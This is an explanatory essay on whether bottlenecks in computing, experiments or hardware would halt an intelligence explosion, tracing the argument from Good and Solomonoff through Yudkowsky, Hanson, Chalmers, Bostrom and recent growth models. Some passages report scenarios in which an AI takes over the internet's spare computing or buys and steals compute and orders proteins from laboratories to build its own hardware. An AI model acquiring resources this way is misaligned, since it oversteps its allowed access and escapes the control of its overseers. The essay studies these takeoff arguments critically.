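# Whether bottlenecks in hardware, software or resources would stop an intelligence explosion

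## What an intelligence explosion is and what a bottleneck would do to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do that work better, and so progress speeds up. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. A weak form of this loop already exists. AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research, as Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Whether the loop could grow strong enough to run away is an open question. Much of the argument is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and especially about how long it would last. If it lasted months, governments and companies would have little time to prepare.

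Sceptics point out that besides intelligence, AI research needs computing power, experiments, data, chips, electricity and money, and that thinking harder does not quickly produce more of these. A bottleneck is an input whose limited supply caps output however much the other inputs grow. The bottleneck objection is that at least one such input would slow or stop an intelligence explosion.

Recent writers have mostly tested this objection on a restricted case, the software-only explosion, in which algorithms improve while computing hardware stays fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) count nearly everything except the machines as software, including model architecture, training methods, data and scaffolding (the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through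 a task in steps). They acknowledge that hardware would in reality keep growing, so assuming it stays fixed is conservative. This assumption also gives sceptics their strongest case, since it rules out any relief from new chips.

### How high different writers set the bar

People define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term only for AI capabilities that "go to infinity in finite time". They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Tadepalli bases his definition of a software explosion on this weaker condition. He requires the growth rate to keep rising as the technology improves, with computing power and human researchers both fixed, and he excludes temporary surges.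 Eth and Davidson require very rapid and accelerating progress that ends in significantly superhuman AI.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson defines an explosion as a gain of at least a hundred-thousandfold in effective training compute within a year, with no extra hardware. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing for the same result counts as a tenfold gain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, which makes Davidson's threshold equal to five years of progress in one. Their model gives roughly a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years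 of progress into one year, and roughly a 20% chance for more than ten. They warn against trusting the exact numbers, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the likelihood of an explosion depends on the threshold chosen.

A bottleneck can therefore refute one claim without refuting another. Suppose a shortage of some input held AI progress to four times its recent pace. Effective compute would then grow ten-thousandfold in a year. That growth is finite and only a tenth of Davidson's threshold, but it amounts to four years of progress in one, which passes the three-year mark that Davidson and Houlden use.

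### Three kinds of growth

Most mathematical treatments start from a single equation. Let A stand for the level of AI technology and dA/dt for the speed at which it improves, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^p, with A = 1 at the start.

The exponent p measures how strongly better AI speeds up further AI progress. A 1% rise in A raises the speed of progress by about p%.

When p is below 1, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. With p = ½, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)². The first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, the second 1.17 and the third 1.66. The growth rate falls from 100% per unit of time at the start to 10% when A reaches 100. When p equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 0.69 units.

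When p is above 1, A grows without limit in a finite time. For p = 2, dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives 1 − 1/A = t, so A = 1/(1 − t). A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75, 8 at t = 0.875 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and the formula diverges at t = 1. The exponential takes 6.9 units of time to reach 1,000, and the curve with p = ½ takes about 61.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is unsure whether anyone in the field believes it would happen. He treats the formula as a fair description of part of the curve, and says it must fail before the curve reaches its vertical asymptote. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. For example, if dA/dt = A log(A), A grows as a double exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date.

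Ord's more important argument concerns what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. If that time has a minimum, for example because no training run can take less than a week, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity by that date, however large the gains per generation. Such a limit would rule out an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it. But it would still permit double-exponential growth, so the limit would not be very reassuring to people living through that growth.

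### Diminishing returns are a different obstacle

Writers often confuse bottlenecks with diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement to take more research effort than the last. Tadepalli explains that returns diminish because each idea can be found only once, and AI researchers have already used up some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Returns can diminish in this way even when nothing is in short supply.

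A toy model from Eth and Davidson illustrates the difference. It starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18). The workforce only doubles each time, so progress slows. In the other, the number of papers needed rises by only half each time (2, 3, 4.5), so the doublings come faster and faster until, in the model, progress becomes infinite at eight months. The tipping point between the two is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

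Neither version contains a bottleneck. To add one, suppose the fixed hardware can run the experiments for only four papers a month, however many AI researchers are available to write them. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | Cost triples each time | Cost rises by half | Cost rises by half, at most four papers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
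| Second | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 6.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Fifth | 10.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 26.4 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

The cap ends the acceleration. After the third doubling, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, and the tenth would take about 19 months. But the capped project still reaches a 32-fold gain less than three months after the uncapped one, and long before the project with steep diminishing returns and no cap.

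The two obstacles also interact. If every doubling had kept requiring two papers, the cap would have held the project to a steady doubling every half month. The pace falls only if each doubling requires more papers than the last. In Davidson's note for Forethought, an imaginary sceptic reasons the same way, arguing that researchers can go no faster once they have made the best possible use of their experiments, and that they then slow down because new ideas need more experiments than old ones did.

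Evidence about one obstacle therefore does not settle the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the objection from computing power depends on computing and thinking being complements, which researchers need together, rather than substitutes, which can replace each other. They separately note that an explosion requires AI to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find, so either obstacle alone would be enough to prevent one.

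### A project of 100 hours

If a research project takes 90 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting for experiments, AI that thinks ten times faster would cut the total from 100 hours to 19. At a hundred times the speed, the project would take 10.9 hours, and at a thousand times, about 10.1. Faster thinking alone can't bring the total below 10 hours, so any speedup beyond a thousandfold would save at most about five more minutes.

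The speed-up therefore has a ceiling of ten times. Even with that ceiling, Ord writes at the end of his paper, AI that made the whole field go ten times faster would deliver "a decade of human-only progress each year", and with it many of the dangers. Exponential progress would still be exponential at ten times the speed, so no explosion would have taken place under the definitions of Tadepalli and of Cunningham and colleagues.

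How far such a ceiling supports the sceptic's case depends on the 10 hours of experiments. If experiments took up half of the project, the limit would be a twofold speed-up, which would hardly be an upheaval. If AI researchers could cut the waiting to two hours, by learning as much from smaller experiments and stopping hopeless ones early, the limit would rise to fiftyfold. Diminishing returns could lower the limit, as harder problems came to need 20 or 40 hours of experiments. In economists' general formula for this kind of ceiling, the crucial number measures how easily thinking can replace the scarce input.

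### Four conclusions a bottleneck might support

A bottleneck in AI research might prevent an intelligence explosion from starting, slow it down, end it sooner, or force it to take another route. These four claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

A bottleneck prevents an explosion from starting only if it holds p at or below 1 from the first round of the loop. A ceiling far above the present pace of research would not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think such an early bottleneck is a real possibility even after AI can do all the work of human researchers, and their rough calibration puts today's loop below the threshold. Even then, a slow takeoff would not be guaranteed. Eth and Davidson give an example of progress that fizzles, in which the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer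 (41 days, then 55, 74 and 100). AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They estimate that this is roughly the yearly growth of the leading systems today, but it would start from AI that already matched human experts at AI research.

Eth and Davidson argue that the time needed to train new models would probably slow an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, as long as each training run can be somewhat shorter than the last. Training a leading system takes months, and the loop would be slow if every generation had to wait that long. But more efficient algorithms also shorten training. In their example, developers who gain a factor of 30 in efficiency could use a factor of 3 to shorten runs and the remaining factor of 10 to train larger models. Ord doubts that runs could keep getting shorter indefinitely. He finds it plausible that once the loop could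 get no quicker, acceleration would give way to steady exponential growth at machine speed, which would itself later flatten out.

Everyone agrees that an intelligence explosion would end somewhere, so the third conclusion matters only if the end comes early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that stall because AI helps with one part of the work and not with another. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing, and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and can rise no further until the other process improves. At the far end of the range, Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient after full automation before it reached its effective limits, and they call this a massive uncertainty. An explosion that stopped after one doubling would have little effect, but a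 millionfold gain would change the world before the bottleneck mattered.

The last possibility is that AI progress gets around the bottleneck. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe feedback loops in which AI improves chip design and production as well as software. They think the hardware loops could still produce an explosion, with a more gradual start, if the software loop never takes off or soon levels out. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company whose AI earns more can also buy more chips. Even within software, a shortage of one input may not stop progress. Davidson's note for Forethought contrasts a "weakest link" picture, in which progress halts when any one input stalls, with a "strongest link" picture, in which researchers need only one workable method out of several: small experiments, better scaffolding, or data that AI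 systems generate for their successors. On the second picture, a shortage of computing power stops the explosion only if it blocks every one of these methods.

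## From Good's argument to the debates of 2008 to 2013

Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes him only a few lines, which come apart into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
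2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute once such a machine exists. Step 4 needs a premise that Good does not supply, that a better designer produces a proportionally better next design and no other input runs short. The word "better" leaves the size of each improvement open, so the improvements might shrink until the series levelled off. It also leaves open how long each round takes and what it uses up. Once a machine has been designed, somebody still has to pay for it, make its parts, power it and test whether the design works.

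Good mainly considered the cost of the first machine. He estimated that simulating a whole human would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would spend even a hundredth of that before seeing a working machine. He expected the hardware to need an enormous number of parts working in parallel, and noted that low power consumption would be valuable. He also guessed, without giving a calculation, that if a machine of ordinary human ability could exist at all, doubling the spending would probably make it ultraintelligent. He gave no similar budget for the explosion itself. He wrote that a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", but did not say who would make the equipment.

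Good had been more cautious a few years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called a development "explosive" if it went far faster than any science ever had, a definition that steady tenfold progress might well meet. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In a note, he wondered whether very large brains would run into organisational problems they couldn't overcome, as companies and countries can. An associate editor of the volume commented that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

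### Solomonoff's equations

In 1985 the loop acquired equations. Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), asked what would happen once AI systems could do as much computer science as the whole human research community. Let c be the size of that community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on AI researchers, measured by how much of a human-sized community it would buy at the starting price. Then

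dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The equation for c says that the community grows by whatever the money buys. The equation for x says that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff sets A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price of computing every four years, which he took to be the normal pace. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

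Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth follows the p = 2 curve, which diverges in finite time for any positive budget R. Divergence takes about 4.5 years with R = 1, 11 years with R = 0.1, and about 21.5 years with R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays it by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff estimated dates for this. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, which he used to represent the research community, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of repeated halving would reduce that to 100 million dollars by about 2025. If spending were ten million dollars a year from then on, R would be 0.1 and the infinity would come in about 2036.

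The dramatic results come almost entirely from the equation for hardware prices. The table holds R at 0.1 and varies only how the price of computing changes.

| Price of computing | Community after 5 years | After 10 years | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 1.5 | 2.0 | 990 years |
| Halves every four years, whoever is working on it | 1.8 | 3.7 | about 30 years |
| Falls faster as the community grows (Solomonoff) | 1.9 | 11.6 | about 11 years |

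The last two cases look almost the same for the first five years. They then diverge because Solomonoff assumes that each halving of the cost of computing takes the same amount of research (four years of work by a community of size 1), no matter how many halvings came before, and that cheaper machines arrive as soon as the research is done. He therefore leaves out diminishing returns and the time needed to run experiments and build factories. All the feedback in his model runs through hardware, which is nearly the reverse of the software-only explosion that recent writers study.

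He acknowledged that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he expected growth of at least a hundredfold, which he thought would be enough of a shock. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept appearing, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The only thing he called a bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take anywhere from one year to fifty.

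### Kelly on "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the bottleneck objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was criticizing a scenario then in circulation, in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It then orders some from laboratories by email, and two days after that it has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology.

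Kelly replies that nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything already written about them, because the data needed do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because cell metabolism is slow. Physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but somebody has to check them against the real system, and those checks can go only as fast as that system does.

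Kelly accepts that machines smarter than humans are probably possible, perhaps well before 2045, and he hopes they will speed up discovery significantly. But he denies that they will do so in "the minute, hour, day or year" after they appear. He is therefore arguing for a slower takeoff. He tells his readers to relax, but a takeoff spread over five or ten years would still fall well within most of their lifetimes.

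Kelly's examples also come from biology and particle physics. An experiment in AI research is usually a computer program, so it doesn't have to wait for biological processes, and it finishes sooner on faster chips or with a better algorithm. Kelly's argument is therefore strongest against claims about what a superintelligence would quickly do in the world, such as curing cancer. It works against the claim that AI could quickly improve AI only if the computers that run the experiments are scarce, a premise that later sceptics have added.

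### One project or a whole economy

Later in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

Yudkowsky thought that a single small project might set off an intelligence explosion with little outside help. If general intelligence rests on a few deep insights, a team that has them does not need a steady supply of other people's inventions. Its system could rewrite its own software, and each new version would be better at rewriting. He argued that nothing in human history is quite like this, because the people who invented farming, science and computers could not use them to redesign their own brains.

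Hanson expected AI to advance as other technologies have, through many improvements by many people. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which made the steam engine possible, which in turn made the railway possible. He also put great weight on content, the many particular things a capable system has to know. One of his examples was Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko had done well in several fields. But, as Solomonoff had already noted, Lenat could not get it to devise good rules for improving itself. Lenat concluded that the program knew too little, and went on to build Cyc, an enormous hand-written store of everyday knowledge. Hanson drew the same lesson. In his view, the scarce input is what everyone else knows and makes, and a project that tried to do without it would fall behind projects that traded.

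Hanson still expected fast change. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites him as predicting a world economy that doubles between once a year and once a month. At the faster rate, output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about where growth would speed up than about whether it would. Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one machine, while Hanson expected it to happen across an economy in which no single project contributed more than a small part.

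Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence that a good architecture can do without accumulated human content. Hanson replied that mastery of one narrow game shows little about what general intelligence requires. Later language models use fairly general learning methods, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but they learned from a vast amount of text written by millions of people. No small project could have produced that text, so on the narrower question of which inputs AI needs from outside, Hanson's emphasis has held up better.

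### Chalmers names the missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers reformulated Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one that is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters".

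A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include disasters, a lack of desire to build such systems, and deliberate efforts to prevent it. Chalmers also considers resource shortages. He grants that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of energy or something else they need, but he finds it far from obvious that this one would do so before AI++. He treats diminishing returns as a separate obstacle. Because Chalmers's conclusion makes an exception for defeaters, a sceptic who points to a shortage of chips isn't contradicting it. But the conclusion is not very informative until someone estimates how likely the defeaters are.

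Chalmers's most useful contribution was to state the premise about design explicitly. The "proportionality thesis", as Yudkowsky quotes it from Chalmers's later replies to critics, holds that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed. David Thorstad later made this thesis a main target of his criticism.

Slightly diminishing returns can reduce an intelligence explosion to a modest improvement. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, on a scale where percentages are meaningful. After 73 generations, the machines are a thousand times as intelligent as the first. But if each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), their intelligence never exceeds about 2.7 times that of the first generation.

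The thesis also measures progress in generations but doesn't specify how long one lasts. If each generation takes a week, 73 of them take less than a year and a half. If each takes a year, because every new machine needs new chips or a long round of testing, they take 73 years. Even if proportionality holds exactly, a bottleneck could therefore determine whether anyone alive today would see the result.

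### Yudkowsky on the returns to thinking

By 2013 Yudkowsky had come to see the dispute as a problem about investment. An AI can spend its mental work on getting bigger, getting faster or getting better designed, and any of these gives it more mental work to spend. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and says the task is to find out what the curve looks like. (Nick Bostrom, whose book Yudkowsky was then waiting for, would call the resistance to improvement "recalcitrance".)

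To introduce the idea, Yudkowsky describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the example distinguishes how much each round returns from how long the return takes to arrive, which are easy to confuse.

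Yudkowsky then sketches three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that invests a million units of work gets back about 13.8, and reinvesting those 13.8 changes the return only in the fifth decimal place. Progress in chips stops too, since faster chips achieve so little that Intel has no reason to build new factories. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has roughly been for the world economy, and AI raises growth gradually. He attributes this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

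Yudkowsky argues for the explosion by appealing to human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. He calls this version "incredibly oversimplified", though he says that a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. Even if he is right, the evidence bears on only one of the two obstacles, because it suggests only that returns need not diminish steeply. Natural selection tests every design by letting an animal live or die, so evolution had all the experiments it could use, over millions of years. Its record therefore can't show how fast a designer would progress if experiments were scarce.

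Yudkowsky treats speed as a separate source of gain from having more minds. When every step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand extra researchers can't finish it sooner, but a mind that runs a thousand times faster can. Good had already expected computer components to pulse about a million times faster than the brain. If thought itself ran a million times faster, a year of thinking would take 32 seconds, and a one-week experiment would feel like a wait of 19,000 years. Waiting for experiments would then limit the pace of progress, as in the 100-hour project, unless the AI could manage with fewer of them.

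In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gains hardware in two stages. It first rewrites its software and buys or steals orders of magnitude more computing power on existing machines, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time those gains run out, he supposes, it is clever enough to design useful proteins, which it orders from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours and uses to build molecular machinery and much faster processors. Kelly had mocked essentially the same scenario five years earlier. Yudkowsky allows time for the deliveries but leaves out the long run of failed attempts on which Kelly based his objection.

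More generally, Yudkowsky expects an AI to work around whatever is in its way, as a firm that runs short of one input looks for another, whereas uranium bricks do not push out the rod that is damping them. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a shortage is always final, but it helps only if a workable alternative exists and is within the AI's reach at the time. Existing computers are a finite stock, so an AI that had taken all it could get would again face a fixed supply. The rest of Yudkowsky's scenario then depends on whether its earlier gains have made it clever enough to produce better hardware by some faster route than building a factory.

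## Bostrom's model of takeoff speed (2014)

Yudkowsky had asked how much an AI would gain from the work it put into improving itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked how long the transition from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence would take. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he devotes a chapter to this question and argues that the transition, if it happens, will probably be explosive. Thorstad, a critic of that view, lists Bostrom and Chalmers among the philosophers who have defended it at length.

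### Slow, moderate and fast

In Bostrom's model, takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and technology of a developed country. It ends when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Both standards are fixed at their 2014 levels, so later improvements in people do not change them. Along the way, the system may reach what he calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement.

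A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and abandon policies that failed. In a moderate one, they would have to rely on the institutions they already had. In a fast one, people might notice nothing until it was over, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations. A three-year takeoff counts as moderate, though it would feel very sudden to most governments.

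Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, though he concedes that a fast or moderate one has no precedent "outside myth and religion". The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the spread of farming took longer.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom treats the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort spent on improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a hundred units of effort a month raise a system's intelligence by ten units a month, its recalcitrance is 10. Recalcitrance often rises as developers use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. Bostrom gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy and the middle is hard, but the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain.

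*What is optimization power, formally?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Bostrom for defining optimization power only through other terms that are just as vague. This is a little unfair, since he does describe it in words. But he gives no unit for it or for intelligence, and he admits that the equation is only qualitative without them. No evidence could refute the equation either, because recalcitrance is just effort divided by progress. His predictions all come from his further claims about optimization power and recalcitrance.

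### Why he expects low recalcitrance

A machine's developers can improve its algorithms, its content (what it knows) or its hardware. Bostrom considers each separately, because a system whose algorithms are very hard to improve might still be easy to improve through its content or hardware.

Bostrom says it is hard to predict how difficult the first human-level AI's algorithms would be to improve, but he describes cases in which recalcitrance could be low. Human-level AI might depend on one missing insight, and when programmers found it, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it. Or an AI might combine a set of specialised techniques with a general reasoning system. As long as the general system gives worse answers than the specialised techniques, improving it adds nothing to overall performance. Once it overtakes them, the whole AI starts to improve as quickly as the general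 system does. Finally, following Yudkowsky, Bostrom argues that people may misjudge progress because they think of a "village idiot" and Einstein as far apart. The two are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI could pass from one to the other quickly.

Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, reconstructed the chapter's argument in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). A commenter there noted that two of these three cases explain only how observers might mistake low recalcitrance for high. The other case, a missing insight, would be a real reason for sudden progress, but any technology could be missing such an insight, and such jumps seldom happen on a large scale.

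Bostrom's clearer case is whole brain emulation, in which a computer would run a detailed copy of a scanned human brain. Making the first emulation might take hundreds of scanning machines. Improving it afterwards would mostly mean editing software, so recalcitrance would fall sharply once the first emulation worked. He expects it to rise again after programmers have removed the obvious inefficiencies.

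Bostrom's argument about content starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages without understanding them as a person would. He imagines a descendant of the program that reads with the comprehension of a ten-year-old, but at TextRunner's speed. It might begin roughly level with a human adult, because it would think much faster but know much less. Within a few weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress, which would make it at least weakly superintelligent without any change to its algorithms. Bostrom uses the term "content overhang" for material that already exists when a machine becomes able to use it.

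More hardware could run more copies of the system, or run it faster. In the short term, twice the money buys about twice as many computers. Bostrom estimates that a system that started on a single PC could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, though one that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. If many projects competed for the same machines, they would drive up the price until running one more copy cost about as much as that copy earned. Over several years, manufacturers could build more factories and improve the chips. Custom chips might add a further factor of 10 to 100.

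A hardware overhang exists if the world already has enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies of human-level software at great speed when that software arrives. Bostrom also considers an algorithm overhang, a stock of improvements already designed but not yet in use. He thinks this is less likely but suggests one possible precedent: researchers shelved neural networks for a while because they took too much computing, then returned to them when graphics processors made them practical to run.

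### The worked example

A takeoff could be fast even without low recalcitrance, because optimization power could grow. Before the crossover, Bostrom expects it to grow because success attracts money, researchers and computers. After the crossover, each gain in the system's ability adds directly to the effort that goes into the next gain.

He illustrates this in a box with some calculus. Let I be the system's intelligence, measured by the optimization power it can apply to itself, and let c be the constant effort that people contribute from outside. Suppose c alone would double the system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, so at first

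dI/dt = c / (1/I) = cI

At the crossover, the system contributes as much as everybody else, so I = c. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, then from that moment

dI/dt = (c + I)I

With t in months after the crossover, the solution is

I / (c + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, as the book states. At 18 months the right-hand side reaches 1, which would require infinite intelligence. The book also gives a thousandfold gain "within 17.9 months", but the gain at that point is only about 260-fold, and it reaches a thousandfold at 17.97 months. Bostrom also describes recalcitrance in this example as constant, but in his equation it falls. Neither error affects the argument. He doesn't take the infinity literally, and expects physical limits to prevent it if nothing else does first.

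The example is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions, since it lasts well over a year. But most of the growth comes at the end, and the last tenfold gain, from a hundredfold to a thousandfold, takes about a week.

### The path of recalcitrance decides the result

The example depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall after the crossover. If it stayed constant from then on, with everything else unchanged, the thousandfold gain would take about 13 and a half years. If it rose in proportion to I, the gain would take over 2,000 years. The first doubling after the crossover would take 7.5 months in Bostrom's version, 10.5 months with constant recalcitrance and 15.4 months with rising recalcitrance. An observer who saw only that doubling would find it hard to tell which path the system was on.

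The pattern is clearer if all the optimization power comes from the system and equals I. The table shows the outcome for four paths of recalcitrance, with the starting value and the constants set to 1.

| Recalcitrance | Effort for each doubling, compared with the one before | Intelligence at time t | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/I | The same | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 0.999 |
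| Constant | Twice as much | e^t | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| I | Four times as much | 1 + t | 1 | 999 |
| I² | Eight times as much | √(1 + 2t) | 1.5 | About 500,000 |

The table's rows are further cases of the growth equation dA/dt = A^p, with p equal to 2, 1, 0 and −1. Only the top row is an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, or even a self-sustaining acceleration. Bostrom uses "explosive" more loosely, to include exponential growth with a short enough doubling time.

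The effort column shows that "constant recalcitrance" is a more pessimistic assumption about research than it sounds, and "falling recalcitrance" a less optimistic one. With constant recalcitrance, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much effort as the last, which is the tipping point in Eth and Davidson's toy model. Recalcitrance falls as 1/I even if each doubling takes just as much effort as the one before, which is what Solomonoff assumed about the price of computing.

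It is unclear whether that assumption is realistic. Bostrom mentions in a note that computing historically advanced with growing investment and a growing workforce, so constant effort would have produced slower progress in hardware. He suggests that software gains may have made up the difference, so that an 18-month doubling for a fixed amount of effort is "more historically plausible", but he doesn't calculate it. The 18-month singularity depends on his being right about this.

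Bostrom has a stronger case for claiming that a takeoff could still be fast or moderate if recalcitrance rose slightly. If each doubling took 2.14 times as much effort as the last, rather than twice as much, a thousandfold gain would take about 10 units of time instead of 6.9. But the speed of a takeoff also depends on how long a unit is. With constant recalcitrance, a system could double every few seconds or every few decades, depending on how high the recalcitrance is. Bostrom thinks doubling in seconds might be possible where growth comes from better algorithms or an overhang, and allows more time for growth that requires physical construction.

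### Whether the model leaves out bottlenecks

Bostrom does not assume that intelligence can get around every delay. He writes that the years children take to grow up weigh strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff through genetic enhancement of humans. He expects better organisations to produce only a slow takeoff, because people run them at a human pace. In a note to a later chapter, he accepts that a superintelligence might need laboratory equipment where design and simulation can't replace experiments. He ends his discussion of takeoff speed by warning that the first human-level AI might need very expensive supercomputers at a time when computing had stopped getting cheaper. For this reason among others, he does not rule out a slow takeoff.

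A bottleneck can enter his equation as higher recalcitrance. Suppose recalcitrance would otherwise be constant, meaning that improvements get no harder to find, but a fixed supply of experiments means researchers can use only one unit of effort. Intelligence then rises by the same amount each month, however clever the system becomes. Dividing the total effort by the rate of progress would give a recalcitrance that rose in proportion to I, as in the third row of the table, and growth would be linear instead of exponential. If recalcitrance would otherwise have fallen as 1/I, the same limit would produce steady exponential growth instead of an explosion.

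The equation can represent bottlenecks, but it represents diminishing returns in the same way, as a higher number in the denominator. The two have different remedies. More experiments would relieve a shortage of experiments, but would help much less if the remaining ideas were hard to find.

The worked example is more vulnerable to the charge. Bostrom adds up the optimization power of the system, the project and the rest of the world, which includes the semiconductor industry. This treats the contributions as substitutes, so if the system contributed a thousand times more than all the others combined, the chip industry could stop work and the pace would hardly change. That would be reasonable if the system could do without new chips or make its own. But if better algorithms and better chips are complements, the sum overstates how much the system can achieve alone, unless recalcitrance rises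 to compensate, and in the example it falls.

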